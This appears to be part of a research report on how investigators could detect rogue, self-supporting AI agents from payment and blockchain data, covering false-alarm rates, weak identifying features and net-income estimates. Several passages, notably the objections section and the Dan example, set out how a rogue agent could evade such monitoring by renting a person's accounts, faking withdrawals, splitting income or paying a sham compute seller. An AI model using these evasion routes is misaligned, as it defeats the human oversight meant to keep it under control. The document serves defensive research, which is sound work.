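Shopping assistants mostly pay by card on a person's behalf. If a user asks for a flight to Madrid under $200, the assistant finds one and pays with the user's card, and the airline gets the money. Hodge describes two standards for such purchases. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects assistants to merchants so that users can buy things within a conversation. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorised what the agent bought.

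Agents placed about $20 million of orders through Stripe's Link wallet between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe processed $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) reports that Link handles only part of Stripe's agent orders, and cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents make 0.4% of online purchases worldwide. eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of purchases in the United States in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

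These totals are small but growing quickly. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through Link's agent wallet rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, from a very low level.

Other agents pay from crypto wallets. In February 2026, Coinbase launched wallets built for agents. These wallets usually hold an allowance. A developer puts in stablecoins, and the agent spends them as it works (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). The data firm Allium counted 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter, worth $3.7 million, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Like the x402 totals, this figure mostly measures what software spends.

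Trading bots are older than either kind of agent. Wu distinguishes them from AI agents because they follow preset rules, whereas agents use language models to assess a situation. A profitable bot adds income to its wallet, although the money normally belongs to its owner. There seems to be no recent total for what trading bots earn, which is a serious gap because a rogue AI that supported itself through routine trading would look more like a trading bot than a shopping assistant.

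| Route | Late-2026 figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agents in the US | $1.44 billion forecast for 2026 | Purchases for people |
| Stripe's Link wallet | $20 million from Black Friday to Cyber Monday | Purchases for people |
| Agents' crypto wallets | $3.7 million in the third quarter | Spending by software, usually from a developer's allowance |
| Trading bots | No recent total | Trading profits, usually the owner's |

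None of these figures measures income that agents keep. If agent shopping on cards doubled, agents themselves might be no richer.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose there are a million agent wallets, of which 100 are rogue. A detector finds 95% of the rogue wallets and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 95 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms, so

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{95}{95+9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

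Investigators would have to check about 106 wallets for each rogue one they found, because legitimate wallets are so much more common.

Counting flags wouldn't reveal much about growth in rogue wallets either. If their number rose tenfold to 1,000, total flags would rise by only about 8%. A 9% increase in legitimate wallets would have the same effect.

In principle, an observer can correct for false alarms. If $f$ is the share of all wallets that the detector flags, $a$ is its false-alarm rate and $d$ is the share of rogue wallets it finds, then

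$$\text{rogue share of wallets} = \frac{f-a}{d-a}$$

With the exact rates, this gives the right answer of 100 rogue wallets. But if the false-alarm rate is really 1.01% and the observer uses 1%, the estimate is 206. Measuring the rate that precisely would take about a million wallets known to be legitimate, as many as the whole example contains.

### What a second test adds

Investigators can do much better if they pursue a wallet only when two different tests flag it. If both tests have the error rates above and make their mistakes independently, they would both flag about 90 rogue wallets and 100 legitimate ones, so 47% of the flagged wallets would be rogue. Requiring a third independent test to agree would leave 86 rogue wallets and one legitimate one, but 14 rogue wallets would escape, because a wallet only has to pass one of the tests.

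In practice, different tests often make the same mistakes. For example, one test might flag wallets that spend mainly on compute, and another might flag wallets from which no owner withdraws money. If a student gives a hobby agent $20 and it spends everything on calls to an AI model, both tests would flag this innocent wallet, because the budget was small and nothing was left to withdraw.

The benefit of the withdrawal test depends on how many of the spending test's false alarms it repeats. The table assumes that 90 rogue wallets fail both tests in each case:

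| Share of false alarms repeated | Legitimate wallets still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |

Investigators could measure this overlap by running both tests on wallets known to be legitimate. If they instead assume the tests are independent, they could conclude that about half their suspects are rogue when the true share is 2%.

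### Features that might separate the groups

One way to judge a feature is to divide the share of rogue agents that have it by the share of legitimate agents that have it. The detector in the example has a ratio of 95. When one wallet in 10,000 is rogue, the evidence needs a combined ratio of about 10,000 for a flagged wallet to have an even chance of being rogue. The percentages below are invented, but they illustrate how far most features fall short of that ratio.

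#### A verified person

On card networks, an agent is usually linked to a named person. According to *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026), Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay over its network, and it ties their payment credentials to individual users.

This check shows who set up the account, but not who controls the agent now. An agent could escape its owner's control after registration or use a stolen login. On blockchains, many honest owners never verify their identity for a wallet. If 95% of rogue agents and 60% of legitimate ones have no verified person, rogue agents are only about 1.6 times as likely as legitimate ones to lack one.

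#### Signed purchase authority

A signed authorisation is better evidence because it can be specific to a purchase. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) explains that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted as part of the payment. If a user asked for running shoes and the agent bought server time, the mismatch should be visible in the record.

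However, an agent that has taken over a person's login could approve its own purchases, and a user may give an agent very broad authority. The legal label "authorised" can also show little about what the user knew. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Target's terms treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper, which makes the shopper responsible for the agent's mistakes.

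Flagging every wallet without a human signature would flag most legitimate agents that buy data with small crypto payments through x402. The agent signs these payments with its own key, so the signature doesn't show that a person approved them. Checking for a human signature also covers only what an agent buys, and a rogue agent could earn money for months without using a card.

#### Refunds and taxes

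If a business refunds unhappy customers and pays tax, someone can normally be held responsible for it. But tax records are private, so only authorities could use them widely. A human helper could also file a tax return for money that a rogue agent earned.

Refunds are easier to see on a blockchain but also easier to imitate, since a rogue agent might refund customers just to keep them. A lack of refunds is also weak evidence that a seller is rogue. An honest seller that charges a tenth of a cent may never refund anyone, and Visa notes that there is no settled way to reverse a faulty payment when agents make thousands of payments an hour and pay other agents in turn.

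#### Spending mainly on compute

A self-funding agent has to buy compute unless it steals it, but legitimate agents buy compute too, so heavy spending on compute is only weak evidence that an agent is rogue. Calls to AI models are the largest category of x402 purchases in Chainalysis's research, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). If 80% of rogue wallets and 50% of legitimate ones spend mainly on compute, the ratio is again 1.6. A rogue agent on stolen servers wouldn't show this spending at all.

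Finding a wallet that pays for compute with money earned from customers would be more informative. That would exclude agents funded by an allowance, but not legitimate agents designed to cover their own costs, such as Conway's automatons.

#### No withdrawals by an owner

People who own a profitable agent usually want some of the profit, so a lack of withdrawals can be evidence that an agent is rogue. This evidence is weak across all wallets, because most agents have nothing to withdraw, but stronger among wallets that have made a profit for several months. If 90% of rogue wallets and 5% of legitimate wallets in that group had no withdrawals, a lack of withdrawals would be 18 times as common among the rogue wallets.

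This is probably the most useful of the five features, but a rogue agent could fake withdrawals by sending money to another address it controls. It might also make real payments to a backer or a human helper. And some honest owners leave profits in the wallet for years.

Even if the three features with ratios were independent, their ratios would multiply to only about 46. At that combined ratio, if one in 10,000 profitable wallets were rogue, a profitable wallet with all three features would have only about a 1 in 220 chance of being rogue.

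### When every feature points the wrong way

In one hypothetical case, Dan rents his bank and freelance accounts to a rogue agent in exchange for most of its income. He doesn't control the agent, which would carry on elsewhere if he closed the accounts. In another, Mei runs a legitimate agent that sells market data and receives payment in an unregistered crypto wallet. She values her privacy, leaves the earnings in the wallet to pay for compute, and can switch the agent off at any time.

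| Feature | Rogue agent using Dan's accounts | Mei's legitimate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verified person | Dan | None visible |
| Signed purchase authority | Given through Dan's login | None |
| Refund or tax trail | In Dan's name | None visible |
| Spending mainly on compute | No, because most income goes to Dan | Yes |
| Withdrawals by an apparent owner | Yes, Dan's share | None |

A detector that used these five features would clear Dan's tenant and flag Mei's agent. Payments don't show who could switch an agent off.

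Banks have begun to restrict agents that use people's accounts. JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials, and Wells Fargo now makes customers liable for the agents they authorise, according to Inc. Russia. These rules may deter people from lending their accounts, but to enforce its ban JPMorgan still has to recognise agents when they log in. Merchants already find this difficult. In a survey in PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, 12% of merchants couldn't tell agents from human visitors at all, and another 37% could recognise visits from AI platforms but lost track of them before a purchase.

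A person whose account an agent has stolen may eventually notice and complain. Dan has no reason to complain, so investigators would need other evidence, such as logs showing that the account did skilled work while he was asleep.

### Is legitimate commerce large enough to hide rogue agents?

Legitimate agents can drown out rogue ones only if there is a lot of legitimate activity, and there still isn't much on blockchains. The data company Bitquery counted $2.6 billion in payments with the same form as x402 payments on five blockchains in August. Almost nine-tenths of that came from one bridging contract on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. The payments that Bitquery attributes to agents on Base and Polygon came to about $57,000.

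Now suppose 100 rogue agents each earned $350 a month through x402, just enough to cover the running costs in earlier examples. How visible their combined $35,000 would be depends on what an observer compares it with:

| Comparison | Monthly total | $35,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent payments on Base and Polygon, August (Bitquery) | $57,000 | 61% |
| Agent payments on blockchains, third-quarter average (Allium) | $1.23 million | 2.8% |
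| All payments in x402 form, August (Bitquery) | $2.6 billion | 0.001% |

Allium's monthly average for agent payments is more than 20 times Bitquery's, so the two clearly define agent payments differently. Even by Allium's figures, though, genuine commerce is fairly small, and rogue agents could hide their income much more easily in the unfiltered traffic.

An observer can easily exclude the Arbitrum bridge because it is one contract. Manufactured payments are harder to exclude, and Ling and colleagues found no sign of independent demand in about 85% of x402 payments on Base. Wash trading is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to finding rogue income today than honest agents are.

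Investigators would also have fewer than a million wallets to check. About 4,000 buyer wallets account for roughly 90% of x402 spending after filtering, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, and Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers on Base in a month. If 100 of those sellers were rogue, the detector from the earlier example would produce 95 correct flags and 842 false alarms, so about 10% of its flags would be right. That rate is still poor, but investigators could check the 937 flagged wallets by hand.

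Growth in card shopping wouldn't necessarily change this. BTC-ECHO reports that Circle expects cards to handle agent purchases that consumers start, and stablecoins to handle payments between machines. In that case, more card shopping might crowd bank records without crowding the blockchain. A shopping assistant with a crypto wallet only spends money, so an observer looking for agents that earn money could ignore wallets that receive funds from only one source. This would miss a rogue agent with a single large customer.

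However, cards and crypto are becoming less separate. COINTURK reports that Stripe lets some US users give a shopping agent called Instinct a USDC budget, which Link makes available through a single-use virtual card for each purchase. Since July, Coinbase has let merchants accept stablecoins from agents through x402. Its head of AI products, Lincoln Murr, says the main obstacle to growth is that agents lack wallets with money in them.

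If that obstacle disappears, the million-wallet example could quickly become realistic. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, had more than 10 million active users in November, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). If one in ten gave it a crypto wallet, that alone would create a million legitimate agent wallets. Merchants selling to those agents would also have more genuine customers, so a rogue seller with a steady income would stand out less.

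Existing datasets wouldn't necessarily separate that seller from the others. Dune classifies the agent payments in its dataset as business-to-business commerce, with "high" confidence, because of their protocol labels. It would count a rogue agent's sales of data through x402 in the same category.

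## Using net income as a warning sign

Investigators who want to know whether suspected rogue agents can support themselves need to combine the clustering, filtering, tracing and billing evidence from earlier sections for the agents' wallets. Each type of evidence has errors large enough to change the answer, so investigators should calculate a lower and an upper bound at every step.

### Combining the measurements

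The table gives invented figures for one group in two consecutive quarters:

| | First quarter, floor | First quarter, ceiling | Second quarter, floor | Second quarter, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money received | $420,000 | $620,000 | $650,000 | $780,000 |
| After removing internal payments | $190,000 | $420,000 | $350,000 | $520,000 |
| After also removing subsidy (external revenue) | $40,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
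| Costs paid on the blockchain | $60,000 | $70,000 | $75,000 | $85,000 |
| Costs paid elsewhere | $30,000 | $80,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Total costs | $90,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| **Net income** | **−$110,000** | **$210,000** | **$40,000** | **$300,000** |

The first quarter's figures come from five steps:

1. **Choose the clusters.** The investigators are sure of the addresses that received $420,000. Some other addresses, which received $200,000 from outside buyers, may also belong to the group.
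2. **Remove internal payments.** The group certainly paid itself $200,000 and probably another $30,000. The floor leaves out both amounts, and the ceiling leaves out only the first.
3. **Remove subsidy.** The investigators trace $120,000 to the creator and can't trace another $30,000.
4. **Add up the costs.** The group paid $60,000 to known compute sellers and $10,000 to a payment processor for something that may have been compute. Its creator paid at least $30,000 by card, and the agents' activity suggests that the true figure could be as high as $80,000.
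5. **Subtract costs from revenue.** The lowest net income combines the lowest revenue with the highest costs, and the highest does the reverse:

$$N_{\min} = R_{\min} - C_{\max} \qquad N_{\max} = R_{\max} - C_{\min}$$

In the first quarter, the group's net income could have been anywhere from a loss of $110,000 to a profit of $210,000, so the investigators can't tell whether it covered its costs. The midpoint is a profit of $50,000, but nothing in the evidence makes that figure more likely than other values in the range. In the second quarter, the group made at least $40,000, so it covered its costs.

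Most of the uncertainty in the first quarter's net income comes from the doubtful addresses. Net income was between $90,000 and $210,000 if they belong to the group and have no costs of their own, and between −$110,000 and $10,000 if they don't belong to it. Finding out who controls them would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better data on the card payments would.

Net income may not have risen from one quarter to the next, and could have fallen from $210,000 to $40,000. If the true figure was at the same relative point in each quarter's range, net income rose by between $90,000 and $150,000. That assumption may not hold if the group changed how it hides money between quarters.

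Qu and colleagues provide a useful checklist of costs: model calls, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An investigator who has the actual bills shouldn't add failed attempts separately, because the bills already include them.

Cost estimates can also go out of date quickly. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built and published an iPhone app. Partway through, without prompting, the agent reorganised its work and cut its running costs tenfold. A group of agents that did the same could become profitable without gaining any new customers.

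Investigators can partly check the result against the group's balance. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency for AI agents, treats an agent's new balance as its old balance plus revenue minus costs. If investigators also include subsidies, withdrawals and price changes, the total should match the balance in the wallets. If it doesn't, they have missed something, but even a matching total can include money they have misclassified.

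### When one agent earns nearly everything

Suppose the group's revenue and costs match the floor estimate, and it contains 100 agents that each cost $1,600 in the second quarter. One agent took in $190,000 and the other 99 took in $10,000 between them, or about $101 each. The group's net income was $40,000, but without its top earner it would have lost $148,400.

If the agents share a wallet, the top earner can support all of them for as long as it keeps its customers. If each agent has its own wallet, the other 99 will run out of money unless someone helps them, while the top earner has $188,400 left to spend on copies of itself.

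Investigators should therefore also report how many agents cover their own costs and what the group would earn without its top earner. They shouldn't dismiss that agent as an outlier, though. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few self-funding agents could matter a great deal if they can copy themselves and are hard to shut down.

### Patterns that would suggest growth

One profitable quarter could come from a single large contract. Several in a row would be better evidence, but Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can support itself with only occasional profits. For example, one that makes $60,000 in one quarter and loses $15,000 in each of the next three is still $15,000 ahead after a year. A rule that required two profitable quarters in a row would miss this agent, but one based on total net income over the year would catch it.

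A growing number of independent payers would suggest that the income doesn't depend on one customer. Investigators should count clusters of payers, not wallets. They should also check how much each cluster spends, because 400 new payers who contribute $4 in total make no difference to the group's survival.

Spending the surplus on compute would show that the group is using its profits to expand. Investigators should measure the compute purchased in hours or model calls, since a 50% rise in spending buys no more compute if prices also rise by 50%. Legitimate agents may show the same pattern. *The Agent Economy*, for example, proposes smart contracts that automatically reinvest an agent's revenue when a surplus builds up.

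Compute sellers may be the first to notice such purchases but may not report them. In Ånestrand's fictional scenario, a cloud provider notices several accounts buying large amounts of compute with crypto and realises that a powerful AI may be behind them. Someone at the provider copies the model and sells access to it.

A reasonable rule might be to investigate an agent when the floor for its net income over a year is above zero and either its number of independent payers or its compute purchases are rising. The threshold would be a guess until researchers had tested it on labelled agents. Even a well-tested rule would flag successful legitimate agents, because it detects growth, not whether anyone controls the agent.

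### Testing what happens when a creator stops paying

An agent that keeps running after its creator stops paying gives more direct evidence of independence. Researchers could test this fairly by following agents whose creators all stopped paying in the same month and similar agents whose creators kept paying. They should choose both groups before they know which agents survive. Repeating the test a year later would show whether agents were becoming more independent.

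In this invented example, each group has 100 agents:

| After six months | First test | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Creator kept paying: still running | 70 | 80 |
| Creator stopped paying: still running | 10 | 30 |
| of which, living on savings | 5 | 12 |
| of which, supported by a new backer | 3 | 8 |
| of which, covering costs from customers | 2 | 10 |

Among agents that lost their creator's support, the number of survivors triples. The comparison group improves only slightly, so more reliable software probably explains little of the change. But most of these survivors run on savings or a new backer's money. The number that support themselves rises from two to ten.

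Creators' reasons for ending a subsidy could distort the result. Some do so because their agent is profitable, and others because it has no prospects. A cleaner test would use a subsidy that ends for an unrelated reason, such as a platform closing its free-credit scheme. Researchers who run their own agents could choose at random which ones lose their allowance. The data for both groups should also cover the same dates, so that an event such as the January 2026 facilitator fee affects them equally.

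It may be hard to tell when a creator stopped funding an agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, notes that nothing on a blockchain marks an owner's death or departure. A creator who pays once a quarter or switches to paying by card can look as though they have left.

It can be just as hard to decide when an agent has stopped for good. Hu and Fangting note that an agent with an empty wallet is only frozen, and anyone can revive it years later by sending it money. Researchers could count an agent as stopped after 60 days without activity and record any later revival separately. Otherwise, an agent revived with a stranger's money would look as if it had supported itself.

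Some agents stop running for reasons unrelated to their bills. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment in which an agent "dies" if the total value of its token falls below a set level. Its remaining assets then go to its parent, the agent that created it. An agent's survival therefore depends on what traders pay for its token, and the assets a parent inherits could look like revenue.

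OpenLife, the Japanese experiment with six agents, is the closest real example, but it had no comparison group without the daily allowance. The $5 book sale came about five weeks after the allowance began, so the experiment can't show whether the sale would have happened without it. Masumori and colleagues also caution that the timing of their software changes doesn't show what caused the agents' behaviour.

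### Income in published warning frameworks

Published lists of warning signs for loss of control cover how AI systems acquire resources but contain little about income. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes an indicator, which is a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

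One of their seven indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition. They suggest looking for unusual API calls, network connections and permission requests, and for attempts to take data out of a system. None of these measures income, and income alone wouldn't show that an agent lacked authorisation, because an agent could make $300,000 a quarter with its owner's approval.

The warning scale runs from 0 to 5, and having three or more indicators in a single case is one sign of level 4. Positive net income, more customers and more compute would not count as three indicators, because one successful business could produce all of them. Together they would support at most the indicator for resource acquisition. Evidence that the agent had also deceived its operator and resisted shutdown would be much more serious.

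Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, come closer to using financial evidence. They list crypto wallet activity that doesn't fit known human patterns among the possible signs of a power-seeking agent, and suggest that billing records could supplement other evidence. But their summary of 12 observable traces doesn't include wallets or income. They consider traffic to the companies that run AI models more reliable evidence, and say that an agent's financial activity is hard to distinguish from ordinary automated traffic. They stress that nobody has validated their methods against a confirmed case.

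*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) breaks the risk down into 13 aspects of behaviour and assesses them together rather than as separate warnings. Net income could likewise support other evidence. If investigators already had evidence that a group of agents was outside anyone's control, positive net income would suggest that cutting off its backer wouldn't stop the group.

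### Objections to using income

Net income may turn positive too late to serve as an early warning. Agents could first spread using a backer's money or stolen compute, and a population that doubles every three months would quadruple while investigators waited for two profitable quarters. Investigators could act sooner if they watched for the self-funding ratio approaching 1. Even a late profit would show that the group had become harder to stop by cutting off its outside support.

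A rogue agent might also hoard its money. If a group saves $60,000 a quarter for a year, its compute spending stays flat and the group doesn't appear to be growing. It could then spend the $240,000 on 480 new copies at $500 each. Investigators who track total net income would see the savings build up, as long as the money stays in visible wallets.

Concealment is a bigger problem because it can make measured income fall while true income rises. Measured income will be too low if the group hides revenue and too high if it hides bills, so the floor on net income needs a generous allowance for costs. If the floor is still above zero, the group is probably supporting itself, but a low or falling estimate is weak evidence about its true income.

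Publishing a threshold would make it easier to evade. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent's output could cost about $75 a day, or roughly $6,800 a quarter. Ten such agents could earn enough to pay for their output and still stay below a group threshold of $100,000 a quarter. A more profitable group could split its income among seemingly unrelated clusters, or pay inflated bills to a fake compute seller that it controls.

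An agent doesn't have to know the rule to evade it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at avoiding detection or making money would outcompete the others. Suppose there are 100 visible copies and 100 hidden ones. Each quarter, investigators remove half of the visible copies while the hidden ones increase by 25%. After a year, about six visible and 244 hidden copies remain. If every copy earns the same amount, measured income has fallen by 94% even though the total number of copies has grown by 25%.

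Keeping the exact threshold secret would make evasion harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the method. Investigators could instead publish the method and examine some groups below the threshold at random. Splitting income and faking bills cost money and can leave traces, so investigators would probably still catch careless groups with this signal.

The objection that rising token prices would inflate a group's net income is the easiest to answer. Investigators can exclude these gains by valuing each payment on the day it arrives and not counting later price changes as revenue. They should still report the holdings separately, because the group could sell the tokens to pay for compute.
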